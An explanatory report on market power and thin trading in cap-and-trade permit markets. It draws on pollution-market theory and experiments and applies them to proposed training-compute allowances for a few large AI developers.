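# Market power and thin trading in permit markets with few large participants

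## How permit markets work and who would hold training-compute allowances

In a permit market, also called cap-and-trade, a government limits the total amount of some activity, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets the holders trade them. Governments have used permit markets mostly against pollution. The European Union launched its carbon market in 2005 and at first issued too many permits, so prices crashed. Regulators then tightened the limit, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, according to *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026).

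The economic case for permit markets assumes that no participant is large enough to move the price. Real markets often fit this assumption poorly. Montero (2009) notes in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995–99 in the American sulfur dioxide market. The problem would probably be sharper for the tradable allowances that several writers proposed in 2026 for the computation ("compute") used in AI, because a handful of companies do most of the work at the frontier. No government runs such a market, so what follows about its behaviour is inferred from models and from other markets.

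### From the cap to surrender

The regulator first sets a cap, the total number of permits for a period, usually a year. Each permit (or allowance) covers one unit, such as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The regulator then sells the permits, usually at auction, or gives them away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) lists the EU, China, California and South Korea among the systems that allocate permits for free, and attributes this to the fear that firms would otherwise move to places with laxer rules.

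Regulators use a formula to decide how many free permits each firm receives. Under grandfathering, the allocation is A = γH, where H is the firm's historical emissions and γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Under benchmarking, the more common method, it is A = O × B × C, where O is the firm's output (tonnes of steel, say), B is the emissions per unit of output that the regulator considers efficient, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can set for each firm. A steelmaker that emits less per tonne than the benchmark ends up with spare permits.

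Firms then trade permits. At the end of the period, each firm surrenders one permit for every unit it has used and pays a heavy penalty for any shortfall. Most systems also let firms keep unused permits for a later period, which is called banking.

### Why the first owner should not matter

A firm's marginal abatement cost is what it costs the firm to operate with one permit fewer. For example, if two firms, A and B, would each emit 50 tonnes without a cap, a combined cap of 60 tonnes requires them to cut 40 tonnes between them. Firm A's first tonne of cuts costs about $1, its second about $2, and so on. Firm B's costs rise three times as fast.

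Suppose each firm receives 30 permits and cannot trade. Each cuts 20 tonnes, at a total cost of $200 for A and $600 for B. But B's last tonne costs $60 and A's only $20, so both gain if A cuts more and sells the freed permits to B. They trade until the last tonne costs both firms the same, which happens at a permit price of $30, with A cutting 30 tonnes and B cutting 10. A has sold 10 permits for $300, and the total cost of the cuts has fallen from $800 to $600.

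Now give all 60 permits to A. At $30 it still pays A to cut 30 tonnes, use 20 permits and sell the other 40. Give all 60 to B, and B keeps 40 and sells 20. The final use is the same every time, and only the money differs. The algebra is short. A firm that would emit *u* without regulation, holds *a* free permits and chooses to emit *e* faces a total cost of

C(u − e) + p(e − a),

where C is its abatement cost and p the permit price. The cheapest choice of *e* satisfies C′(u − e) = p: the firm cuts until its marginal abatement cost equals the price. The allocation *a* has dropped out, because it changes the firm's wealth and nothing else. Every firm faces the same p, so every firm ends with the same marginal cost, which is the efficient allocation. The economist W. David Montgomery proved the general version of this result in 1972. It is the main reason why regulators feel free to hand out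 permits on political grounds and leave efficiency to the market.

For compute, the counterpart of marginal abatement cost is the value a developer loses by training with one unit less. Bornstein and Bedi use a simple version, assuming that a model's loss (roughly, its error) falls as 1/x^k when a company uses x FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). One more FLOP is then worth k/x^(k+1), which shrinks as x grows. Without a permit system, a company stops adding compute when that value falls to *a*, its own cost per FLOP (hardware, power and cooling). With permits at price *b*, it stops at *a* + *b*. Again, the number of permits it received doesn't affect how much compute it uses.

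### Market power and thin trading

The derivation used price-taking only to hold p fixed while the firm chose *e*. If the firm's own purchases push the price up, the condition becomes C′(u − e) = p + p′ × (e − a), where the price impact p′ is the rise in price when the firm takes one more permit. The condition now depends on the allocation *a*, so who first received the permits affects who uses them. Robert Hahn's 1984 analysis of a single large trader starts from this result. Montero defines market power in these markets as the ability of large players to move prices, alone or together.

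Thin trading is a separate problem from market power, though the two often occur together. In a market of 200 small factories that each received about as many permits as they need, no single factory has much effect on the year's supply and demand, but there may be only ten trades a year. A factory that wants 50 permits in March may find only one seller, who can name the price. The last recorded price, from January, is little help in judging whether that price is reasonable.

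A power company that supplies a third of all permits to thousands of buyers on a busy exchange can still raise the price by selling less, even though trades are frequent and the price updates every minute. Bringing everyone's orders together on one day would help the factories a good deal but would not reduce the power company's influence over the price. A compute market with five holders could easily have both thin trading and market power, and fixing one may not fix the other.

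### The proposals

Christoph proposes capping the compute used in high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these runs using compute thresholds and signs of capability, then set the total compute they may use in a period. Developers would obtain permits in units of compute, partly through auctions whose revenue could pay for audits and evaluation in poorer countries. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rule. Unusually, the scheme includes a risk multiplier based on independent evaluators' ratings of each developer's safeguards. A better rating would lower the number of permits a developer needs per unit of compute.

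The multiplier changes the efficiency result, because trade now equalises marginal value per permit instead of per unit of compute. If the permit price is p and a developer's multiplier is m, one more unit of compute costs the developer m × p in permits. A developer rated 0.5 will therefore train until one more unit is worth half as much to it as to a rival rated 1. The scheme is meant to give the safer developer more compute in this way. With few developers, though, a single new rating could shift total demand for permits enough to move the price.

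Christoph observes that frontier development "continues to concentrate in a handful of firms", and acknowledges other difficulties, including defining high-stakes runs, developers splitting their workloads to stay under the threshold, and monitoring that turns into surveillance. Christoph does not list market power among the permit holders as a difficulty.

Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference, the running of finished models for customers, but not training, because they think a cap on training would harm research. They want to lower emissions and improve the position of academics and small companies. Companies would receive free allowances, measured in units of power, under the benchmarking formula, with each company's FLOP use as its output. The companies that use the most compute would therefore receive the most allowances. Bornstein and Bedi defend this as fair because a company with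 hundreds of millions of users could not serve them on the same allocation as a start-up.

Bornstein and Bedi call the market for state-of-the-art AI an oligopoly, but they assume away market power in their model, where companies buy and sell allowances at a fixed price *b* that no trade can move. At that price, companies may want to buy more allowances than others want to sell, and the model has no rule for who goes without. Compute use depends on *b* and not on the size of the cap, so in the model the scheme works like a tax of *b* per FLOP with a lump-sum rebate. The only provision against abuse is the adjustment factor C, which the regulator could lower for a company as a penalty for "monopolistic actions". Bornstein and Bedi do not say what would count as one in the allowance market.

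The most ambitious scheme is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that its publishers call Plan A and offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, and participating countries cap the growth of robots and compute. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes governments auctioning the permits and using the proceeds to pay a citizens' dividend. The scenario lets production of compute and robots grow fourfold a year, though Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary, put the limit on growth at one doubling. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100 equivalents (one H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), and a robot permit costs about $200,000.

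Plan A's permits cover hardware, whereas Christoph's cover training. Plan A addresses concentration by requiring AI companies to publish their research, which would help laggards catch up. If that worked, more companies would bid for permits, but a large bidder could still shade its bids, offering less than the permits are worth to it in order to lower the price.

Academic work on such permits has so far not focused on market power. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, include state-issued compute and robot permits in a survey of ways to spread the gains from AI. They note that a few top firms dominate the market for AI services, but deliberately leave monopoly power out of their framework to focus on the effects of technology.

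### Who has the compute

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates computing capacity from company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from the median estimates.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
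|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies split their chips between the AI laboratory and other businesses. The figures also combine compute for research, training and inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving customers. Other developers may divide theirs differently, so shares of a training allowance could be quite different from these.

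Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

A permit law would have to say whether the owner of the chips or the developer who trains on them must surrender the permits. If owners had to surrender them, Anthropic would depend on Google for its permits, and Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute and competes with Anthropic through DeepMind. If developers had to, the five companies in the table would likely be the large holders.

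### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Five equal permit holders give 5 × 20² = 2,000. Five unequal holders with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% give 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. The estimates in the table give 2,219, close to the unequal case.

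The American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and a rise of more than 100 points as significant, under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 merger guidelines. A merger that exceeds both thresholds is presumed illegal. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reported that the agencies' new leaders confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still describes them as the basis of merger review in July 2026.

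Both worked cases score above the 1,800 threshold. So does every market with only five holders, because the lowest possible score, which comes from equal shares, is 2,000. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates therefore doesn't change this result. A market needs at least six holders to score below 1,800.

Still, the threshold deserves limited weight because it is a policy choice. From 2010 until 2023 it was 2,500, with a rise of more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and neither case would have reached it. It is also a test for mergers, so a market can be at 2,250 without anyone breaking the law.

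The scope of the cap matters more than either point. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the cap covered all AI compute, the five would add only about 555 points to the index, even with a combined share of exactly half. A cap on frontier training alone, such as Christoph's, would exclude most of the other users and push the index back towards 2,200.

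### How compute differs from emissions

Pollution control sometimes involves only a few polluters. Montero discusses a river in southern Chile into which three paper mills and two wastewater plants discharge, a potential permit market with five participants. Carbon and sulfur markets normally have many more participants, including a fringe of small firms that take the price as given and are ready to buy or sell, but there is no obvious fringe of this kind in frontier training.

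Developers may also need permits in large blocks. A power station can emit one tonne less, but a developer plans a training run of a certain size and wants permits for all of it. Suppose the cap is 100 permits and two developers each want 60 for a single run, worth $600 million to one and $480 million to the other. At any price between $8 million and $10 million a permit, only the first developer buys, and 40 permits go unsold. Below $8 million both want to buy, and demand is 120. No price brings demand to exactly 100, so trading can't equalise marginal costs as it does in the two-firm example. It is hard to judge how serious this would be. Bornstein and Bedi's curve is smooth, and a developer could often make do with a slightly smaller run.

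Rivalry between the holders is probably the most important difference. The paper mills on the Chilean river sell into world markets, so selling a permit to a neighbouring mill does not harm the seller. Montgomery's argument depends on a similar condition, because it assumes that each firm's cost depends only on its own cuts. An AI developer that sells an allowance to a competitor helps to train a model it will compete against, so it may refuse a price that would otherwise be high enough.

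Rivals do already sell each other compute, however. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second, for up to $15 billion a year. So a developer will supply a competitor at some price, though that price may well include a large premium. Both companies could also still build more when they made the deal, which they could not do under a binding cap.

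## How one large trader moves the permit price

The simplest case of market power has one large trader facing a fringe of price-takers. Hahn (1984) analyzed this case for a market that lasts a single period. In the model, firms receive their permits free, cannot keep them for later, and sell their products at prices that the permit market doesn't affect. All permits trade at one price, which is an important assumption because most real exchanges don't work that way.

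### The large trader's choice

Montero sets out the model in two stages. The large trader first announces x, the number of permits it will sell, which is negative if it buys. The fringe then buys or sells that amount at whatever price clears the market.

Start with the fringe. It would use v units without a cap, and it holds b permits of its own. After buying x more, it has to cut v − b − x units. If F is the fringe's abatement cost, its firms buy until their marginal abatement cost equals the price:

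p(x) = F′(v − b − x).

Each extra permit the large trader sells lets the fringe avoid its most expensive emissions cut, so the permit price falls by F″, the slope of the fringe's marginal abatement cost.

The large trader takes this into account. It would use u units without a cap and starts with *a* permits, so after selling x it has to cut u − a + x units, at a cost of C(u − a + x). It chooses x to maximise its revenue minus that cost:

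p(x) × x − C(u − a + x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p − x × F″ = C′.

The left side is marginal revenue. Selling one more permit brings in p but lowers the price of all x permits by F″, because they all sell at the same price. The right side is what it costs the large trader to do without the permit.

For a seller, net permit sales x are positive, so marginal revenue is below the price. The seller stops selling while its marginal abatement cost is still lower than the fringe's, so it keeps too many permits and cuts emissions too little. For a buyer, x is negative. Buying one more permit would raise the price of all the permits it buys, so it stops while its marginal abatement cost is still above the price. It buys too few permits and cuts emissions too much. The extra term disappears only when x is zero, which happens only if the large trader's allocation equals its efficient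 use.

### A worked example

Suppose the large trader and the fringe would each emit 2 units without a cap, but only 2 permits exist. Each has a marginal abatement cost equal to the number of units it has cut, so cutting q units costs q²/2. In a competitive market, each would cut 1 unit, the price would be 1, and the total cost would be ½ + ½ = 1.

If the large trader instead receives both permits and sells x, the fringe cuts 2 − x, so the price is 2 − x and the large trader's marginal revenue is 2 − 2x. The large trader cuts x, at a marginal cost of x. Setting 2 − 2x = x gives a sale of 2/3 at a price of 4/3, whereas the efficient sale would be 1. The cuts cost the large trader 2/9 and the fringe 8/9, for a total of 10/9.

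If the fringe gets both permits instead, the large trader buys 2/3 at a price of 2/3. The total cost is again 10/9, with the two sides' costs swapped. The same algebra covers the allocations in between:

| Permits given to the large trader | Its trade | Price | Permits it uses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | buys 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
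| 1.5 | sells 1/3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| 2 | sells 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

Hahn proved more generally that moving permits from the fringe to the large trader raises the price, and that total cost grows as the large trader's allocation moves further above or below the number of permits it would use efficiently. A firm's influence on the price therefore comes from its net trade. A power company that receives 40% of all permits and needs 40% has no reason to move the price, while a smaller company that must buy most of its permits does.

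Even at its worst, trade in the example is far better than no trade. If the fringe had no permits and couldn't buy any, it would have to cut both units at a cost of 2. Perfect trading would save 1 of that, and trading with the large seller saves 8/9. Experimenters define a market's efficiency as the share of the possible saving it achieves, so the large seller's market is 89% efficient.

How far the large trader's sales fall below the efficient amount also depends on how steeply the fringe's marginal abatement cost rises. If the fringe's cost rises only a tenth as fast as the large trader's, the large trader sells 92% of the efficient amount, because selling more barely lowers the price. If the fringe's cost rises ten times as fast, the large trader sells only 52%.

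### Sulfur in Los Angeles

Hahn applied the model to sulfur pollution in Los Angeles. The figures below come from his doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981), which contains an earlier version of the model. The largest polluter, an electric utility, would have held between 23% and 48% of the permits in a competitive market, depending on the cap and on how much natural gas was available to replace high-sulfur oil.

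Hahn assumed something close to the worst case, in which the utility starts with too few permits and is the only buyer. The table gives the results for the historical supply of gas. Prices are in 1977 dollars, for a permit to emit one ton on one day.

| Cap (tons a day) | Competitive price | Price with one large buyer | Utility's competitive share | Utility's share as large buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
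| 149 | $2,720 | $2,720 | 32% | 32% |
| 238 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 43% | 40% |
| 335 | $940 | $650 | 48% | 33% |
| 421 | $810 | $470 | 48% | 44% |

The utility's market power makes no difference at the strictest cap but halves the permit price at the next strictest. Yet Hahn estimated that market power raised the total abatement cost by 0% to 10% across all the cases.

Prices could move a lot at little cost because the engineering estimates of abatement costs rose in steps, with long flat stretches between them. On a flat stretch, shifting a ton of cuts from one firm to another barely raises the total cost. At a cap of 238 tons, the utility gives up three percentage points of the permits, or about 7 tons a day, which is enough to bring the price down to a lower step. The firms that sell to it lose a lot of money, but the region's total abatement cost hardly changes.

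The 10% ceiling isn't very firm. Hahn found that the estimated loss was quite sensitive to small changes in the cost curves. He recommended considering protections against a dominant buyer before opening such a market.

### Giving each firm what it will need

In the model, the regulator can remove the large trader's incentive to move the price by giving it exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. The fringe firms then trade among themselves.

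The regulator doesn't have to set the large trader's allocation exactly right to keep the total cost close to its minimum. In the worked example, the total cost is 1 + (a − 1)²/9, where *a* is the large trader's allocation, so the extra cost grows with the square of the error. An error of half a permit, a quarter of the cap, raises the total cost by less than 3%.

Still, a regulator could easily set the allocation far from the efficient share. Montero points out that regulators rarely know firms' abatement costs, and that politics would stop them from adjusting the allocation every time those costs changed. In Los Angeles, at a cap of 238 tons, the utility's efficient share was 43% with the historical supply of gas but 29% when gas was plentiful. To set the right allocation in advance, a regulator would have needed to forecast the gas supply.

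The regulator also cannot rely on the large trader to report how many permits it needs, because the trader gains by exaggerating. Suppose the regulator moves one permit from the fringe to the large trader. The large trader saves C′ in abatement costs. The fringe then has one fewer permit, which raises the price of each of the x permits the large trader sells by F″. The total gain is C′ + x × F″, which equals p by the earlier condition. Another free permit is therefore worth the full market price to the large trader, however many it already has.

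Permits can be worth far more than the savings from trading them efficiently. Hahn and Noll (1982), in *Tradable Air Pollution Permits in the Overall Regulatory System*, estimated that the right to emit 350 tons of sulfur a day in Los Angeles was worth about $60 million a year. Replacing the existing rules with an efficient market would have saved less than $10 million. Firms would therefore care more about who got the permits than about how well the market worked. Hahn and Noll calculated that the politically easy choice, giving permits to existing polluters in line with the existing standards, would have produced a market highly concentrated on the buying side.

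But lobbying doesn't always make the allocation worse. In *Permit markets with political and market distortions*, Dickson and MacKenzie (2020) model two large firms and a fringe. The large firms first lobby for a pool of free permits, then trade. Each one's share of the pool equals its share of the total lobbying effort. Lobbying costs both firms the same per unit of effort, so the firm with the higher marginal abatement cost lobbies harder and gets more than half of the pool.

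Lobbying that gives one firm more permits than an equal split can reduce or increase the distortion, depending on whether the two firms buy or sell. If both are buyers, the needier firm gets more permits and has less to buy. Its rival has to buy more, but by less than the needier firm's purchases fall, so together they distort the market less than they would after an equal split. The distortion also shrinks if the needier firm buys and the other sells, because both trade less. If both are sellers, lobbying gives more permits to a firm that didn't need them. That firm sells more, its rival sells less, and on balance the distortion grows.

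Dickson and MacKenzie compare lobbying with an equal split, which is easy to improve on. They don't show that lobbying comes close to the efficient allocation, and they leave the cost of lobbying out of their measure of efficiency. The result is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who knows nothing about firms' needs, but it doesn't solve the problem with Hahn's remedy.

Hahn's model assumes that every firm complies and that checking costs nothing. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) added enforcement costs and found that giving the large firm as many permits as it uses is then the cheapest policy only in a very special case.

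### Why a double auction might help

If regulators can't get the permit allocation right, they might still choose trading rules that make it harder for the large trader to move the price. The usual candidate is the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade whenever two offers match. Many stock and commodity exchanges use some version of it.

In a double auction, permits change hands one trade at a time, and each trade can have its own price. Carlén (2003) explains in *Market Power in International Carbon Emissions Trading* why this undermines Hahn's result. The large seller in the worked example stops after selling 2/3 of a permit at a price of 4/3. At that point its marginal abatement cost is 2/3, while the fringe would pay up to 4/3 for more. If the market is still open, the seller can offer a little more at a slightly lower price without losing revenue on the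 earlier sales, which are already settled. It keeps selling until the price equals its marginal abatement cost, which is the efficient outcome.

The small firms don't necessarily benefit. A skilled seller could start near a price of 2, the most they would pay for their first fraction of a permit, and gradually lower the price to 1. This is price discrimination, or charging different prices for the same good. The table compares this outcome with the other two when the large trader starts with both permits.

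| | Competitive market | One price, set by the large seller | Perfect price discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits sold | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Closing price | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Average price | 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Total abatement cost | 1 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Large seller's revenue minus abatement cost | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Fringe's permit payments plus abatement cost | 1.50 | 1.78 | 2.00 |

With perfect price discrimination, the market is fully efficient and closes at the competitive price, but the fringe still pays 2, the same as if it had never traded. An observer who looked only at the closing price and total cost would conclude that no one had market power.

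The fringe firms' best defence is to wait. If they expect the price to end up at 1, they have no reason to pay 1.8 in the first minute. A double auction therefore protects small traders better when they know roughly where the price is heading and are able to wait for it.

### What happened in the laboratory

In Vernon Smith's early double-auction experiments (1981), prices stayed near the competitive level even with a single seller, though traders exchanged fewer units than they would have under competition. Smith explained that buyers held back until the seller gave in, according to Cason, Gangadharan and Duke (2002) in *Market Power in Tradable Emission Markets*. Later experiments with emission permits were less reassuring.

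In *Can auctions control market power in emissions trading markets*, Muller, Mestelman and colleagues (1999) ran eight sessions of three markets each, with ten trading periods per market. The same people traded under both competition and market power. Some sessions started with five buyers and five sellers, then reduced one side to a single trader, then restored the original structure. Other sessions ran in the opposite order. Of the 24 markets, twelve were competitive, six had a single seller and six had a single buyer.

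This design separates the effect of market structure from the skill of particular participants, which are hard to tell apart when one person plays the whole of one side. The large traders often exercised market power, mostly through price discrimination, and single buyers were better at it than single sellers. Prices moved close to the competitive level over time, and efficiency remained high. According to Cason and colleagues, the main effect was on who got the money.

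Cason and colleagues got a more favourable result in their own experiment. They based it on a proposed market for nitrogen discharges into Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne, where one sewage company accounted for about 94% of the discharges from fixed sources. Students at Purdue and Melbourne universities traded in 24 sessions, nearly all with ten periods. In half of the sessions, every small firm received permits for 50% of its emissions, which left the sewage company as the only seller, facing four buyers. In the other half, the experimenters moved 12 tonnes' worth of permits from one small firm to another, which created a second seller. Even then, the sewage company would still have made 84% of the sales in a competitive market.

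In the experiment, any price between 391 and 512 experimental dollars was competitive, and a monopolist charging a single price would have chosen 905. Prices started high and fell, and by the fourth period they were statistically indistinguishable from 512, the top of the competitive range, in both halves of the experiment. Prices were higher with one seller than with two, but sessions varied so much that the difference could have been due to chance.

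The sellers' profits followed a similar pattern. Cason and colleagues measured them with an index that is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The index was close to 0 on average, but in the third period a quarter of the sessions scored almost 0.9 or more.

Prices looked competitive, but much of the waste expected under market power remained. Theory predicted that a monopolist charging one price would realise 83% of the possible gains from trade, and average efficiency in the one-seller sessions was not statistically different from that figure in any period. With two sellers, it was above the predicted 79% in six of the ten periods. The water companies' large fixed costs may explain part of the waste, because a few badly timed trades can leave a company paying for equipment it didn't need. In that case, the waste is weak evidence for or against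 market power.

Carlén tested the effect of a large buyer in an experimental carbon market. Twelve participants represented the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and the United States accounted for about 90% of efficient net purchases. Participants received estimates of every country's marginal abatement costs, two hours of training and fairly high pay. There were five sessions, each with two 35-minute periods. Carlén discarded two of the ten periods, one because of a network fault and the other because a participant had misread a cost schedule. In the table below, efficiency is the share of possible gains realised, and everything else is a percentage of its competitive level. The predictions assume that the United States buys all its permits at a single price, as in Hahn's model.

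| | First periods: predicted | First periods: observed | Second periods: predicted | Second periods: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 83 | 91 | 89 | 98 |
| Closing price | 81 | 94 | 89 | 97 |
| Average price | 81 | 82 | 89 | 94 |
| Amount the US bought | 67 | 100 | 71 | 96 |
| US gains from trade | 144 | 190 | 119 | 126 |
| Other countries' gains | 56 | 46 | 66 | 78 |

The United States, the large buyer, did not hold back its purchases, and the market was highly efficient. Carlén reasonably treats this as evidence against forecasts of large efficiency losses in carbon trading. But in the first periods the United States did better than Hahn's model predicts, and the other countries did worse. In three of those four periods prices started low and climbed to the competitive level, as one would expect with a price-discriminating buyer. By the second period the other traders had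 probably learned not to sell so cheaply at the start.

These results call for caution, partly because they come from only eight periods. Carlén chose doctoral students with proven negotiating skills to play the United States, while undergraduates played most of the other countries, so some of the large buyer's gains may reflect ability. The instructions also told participants that prices in such auctions tend to finish near the efficient level, which could have helped push prices there.

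Sturm (2018), in *The Influence of Information and Experience on Market Power in Emissions Trading*, tried to fix some problems with earlier experiments, partly by collecting more independent observations. Efficiency was high even when one side of the market was dominant, but persistent price discrimination shifted profits strongly towards that side. When participants had experience, efficiency rose and the dominant side's advantage shrank considerably, though in some groups that side still made more than competitive profits.

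### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The double auction looks like a good safeguard when judged by efficiency and closing prices, but in every experiment except Port Phillip Bay, three of the four, it looks much weaker when judged by profits and average prices. Price discrimination would produce this pattern, so the findings conflict less than they first seem to.

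Information is a popular explanation for the rest, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a 1999 experiment by Robert Godby, the large trader knew the small firms' costs, while the small firms knew only their own. Prices and volumes came out close to the market-power prediction. Cason and colleagues suggest that the extra knowledge may have made the large trader more willing to wait out the small firms' resistance. But when they told the large seller in their own experiment the range of the other firms' costs, the results changed little. Sturm also found that telling participants about the market's structure made no difference.

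Carlén offers another reason for Godby's results. Several of the small firms could not trade profitably over a wide range of prices, or risked becoming unable to. Such firms may be reluctant to speculate against the large trader, and speculation helps pull prices back to the competitive level.

Experience seems to matter more. Sturm's experienced participants were much harder to exploit, and in Carlén's experiment the other countries got 46% of their competitive gains in the first period and 78% in the second. With experience, small traders learn where the price will end up, which they need to know in order to wait. This is easiest to learn when the same market repeats, as in a laboratory. Real permit markets change from year to year, so traders may learn less from experience.

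The trading rules could explain much of what Cason and colleagues found. They warn that the double auction strongly tends to produce competitive outcomes, and that a large seller might do better in one-to-one bargaining or in a market where sellers post fixed prices. Their results therefore shouldn't reassure a regulator who plans to let firms arrange trades privately.

### A developer with too many or too few allowances

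The same reasoning roughly applies to a single large AI developer in a market for training-compute allowances. It fits a broad cap best, because a cap on frontier training alone would leave no obvious fringe of small traders who take the price as given.

Suppose a developer would use 30% of the allowances in an efficient market, and the rest of the market values compute in the same way but on a larger scale. If the regulator gives the developer 40%, it should sell 10 percentage points. In Hahn's model with linear marginal values, it sells about 7.7 points and trains with the remaining 32.3%. The price is too high, and smaller developers train less than they should. If the regulator gives it 20%, it buys about 7.7 points and ends up with 27.7%. The price is then too low, and smaller developers with allowances to sell receive less than they would in a competitive market.

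Trading corrects most of a bad allocation, leaving about 23% of the error. If the efficient share were 50%, a third would remain, as in the worked example. These figures depend on the assumed curves, and they don't account for the possibility that a developer with a surplus might sell far less to keep allowances from competitors.

An allocation based on past compute use would probably differ a lot from what developers need, because their needs change quickly. A fast-growing developer would be short of allowances and would act as a large buyer. One that had fallen behind would have a surplus and could become a large seller. Christoph's risk multiplier could produce a similar change overnight. If a better safety rating cut a developer's multiplier from 1 to 0.5, the developer would need only half as many allowances for its planned training and might switch from buying to selling.

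If the government auctioned every allowance, no developer would start with any to sell. But the biggest developers would all be large buyers, with a reason to bid for fewer allowances than they need.

Judging by the experiments, a double auction would probably reduce the waste from a bad allocation of permits. It would do less for a small developer that had to buy from a large one, because a small trader's main protection is being able to wait for a better price. A developer that has already rented chips and has a training run due to start may not be able to wait.

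## Markets in which every trader is large

Hahn's model needs a fringe of price-takers, and a cap that covered only frontier training would leave hardly any. Economists first studied markets with several large traders by adding those traders to Hahn's model and keeping the fringe. Westskog (1996) did this in *Market Power in a System of Tradeable CO2 Quotas*, where the traders are countries. Each large country chooses how many permits to buy or sell, taking the other large countries' trades as given, and the price-takers then clear the market. Each large trader still sets marginal revenue equal to its marginal abatement cost, as in Hahn's model, so the distortion disappears only if each starts with exactly the permits it would use in an efficient market.

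### What happens as the fringe shrinks

Montero shows with an example that this model fails when the fringe is small. Two large traders would each emit 1 unit without a cap, and each has a marginal abatement cost of 2q after cutting q units. One starts with 1 permit and the other with none. In the efficient outcome, the first sells half a permit to the second at a price of 1 per permit. The fringe already has the permits it needs, so its net trade is zero.

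If the fringe is as big as one of the large traders, the model predicts a sale of a quarter of a permit, half the efficient amount, which seems reasonable. Montero then shrinks the fringe to a thousandth of that size, and the predicted sale falls to about 0.0005. One trader makes almost all the cuts, at a total cost of about 1. If the two large traders bargained with each other, each would cut half a unit and the total cost would be about 0.5.

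Trade can fall far short of the efficient amount even when the fringe isn't tiny. In this example, if the fringe is *s* times the size of one large trader, trade is s/(1 + s) of the efficient amount, or about 9% when the fringe is a tenth of that trader's size.

In the model, each large trader takes the other's trade as fixed, so the seller expects the fringe to absorb any extra permit it sells. A tiny fringe will do so only at a far lower price. The seller also cannot deal directly with the large buyer.

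Godal (2005) ran into the same problem in *Strategic markets in property rights without price-takers*, which simulates the carbon market planned under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that gave most industrialised countries tradable emission permits for 2008–2012. Godal started with 21 price-taking traders, counting the EU as one, and turned them into large traders one at a time. With only price-takers, they traded permits for 505 million tonnes of carbon a year at $141 a tonne. When the United States alone used its market power, the price fell to about $85 and annual trade fell by about 35 million tonnes.

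Reclassifying Australia, which made barely 1% of the purchases, had a bigger effect on trade, reducing it by about 87 million tonnes. When Iceland was the only price-taker left, there was almost no trade and the total cost had roughly quadrupled. The forecast depended heavily on an arbitrary decision about which countries counted as small.

In Godal's alternative, every government is a large trader. Each first decides how many permits to bring to a common pool, and the pooled permits are then sold at a single price to whoever values them most. Sellers hold some permits back. With all 21 governments acting this way, the total cost rises by only about 20%, an increase equal to roughly 7% of the gains from trade.

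### Trading by schedule

In other models without a fringe, traders submit schedules. Montero describes a 2009 model by Malueg and Yates in which each firm tells a market maker how many permits it would buy or sell at every possible price. The market maker adds up the schedules, finds the price at which purchases equal sales, and carries out all the trades at that price. Buyers understate what permits are worth to them to push the price down, and sellers overstate it to push the price up, so both trade too little.

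*Oligopoly meets oligopsony* (Wirl, 2009) compares the result to double marginalisation, the loss that arises when two firms in a supply chain each add their own margin. *On the Endogeneity of Market Power in Emissions Markets* (Lange, 2012) lets the initial allocation determine who has market power, so the economist no longer has to sort traders into large and small beforehand.

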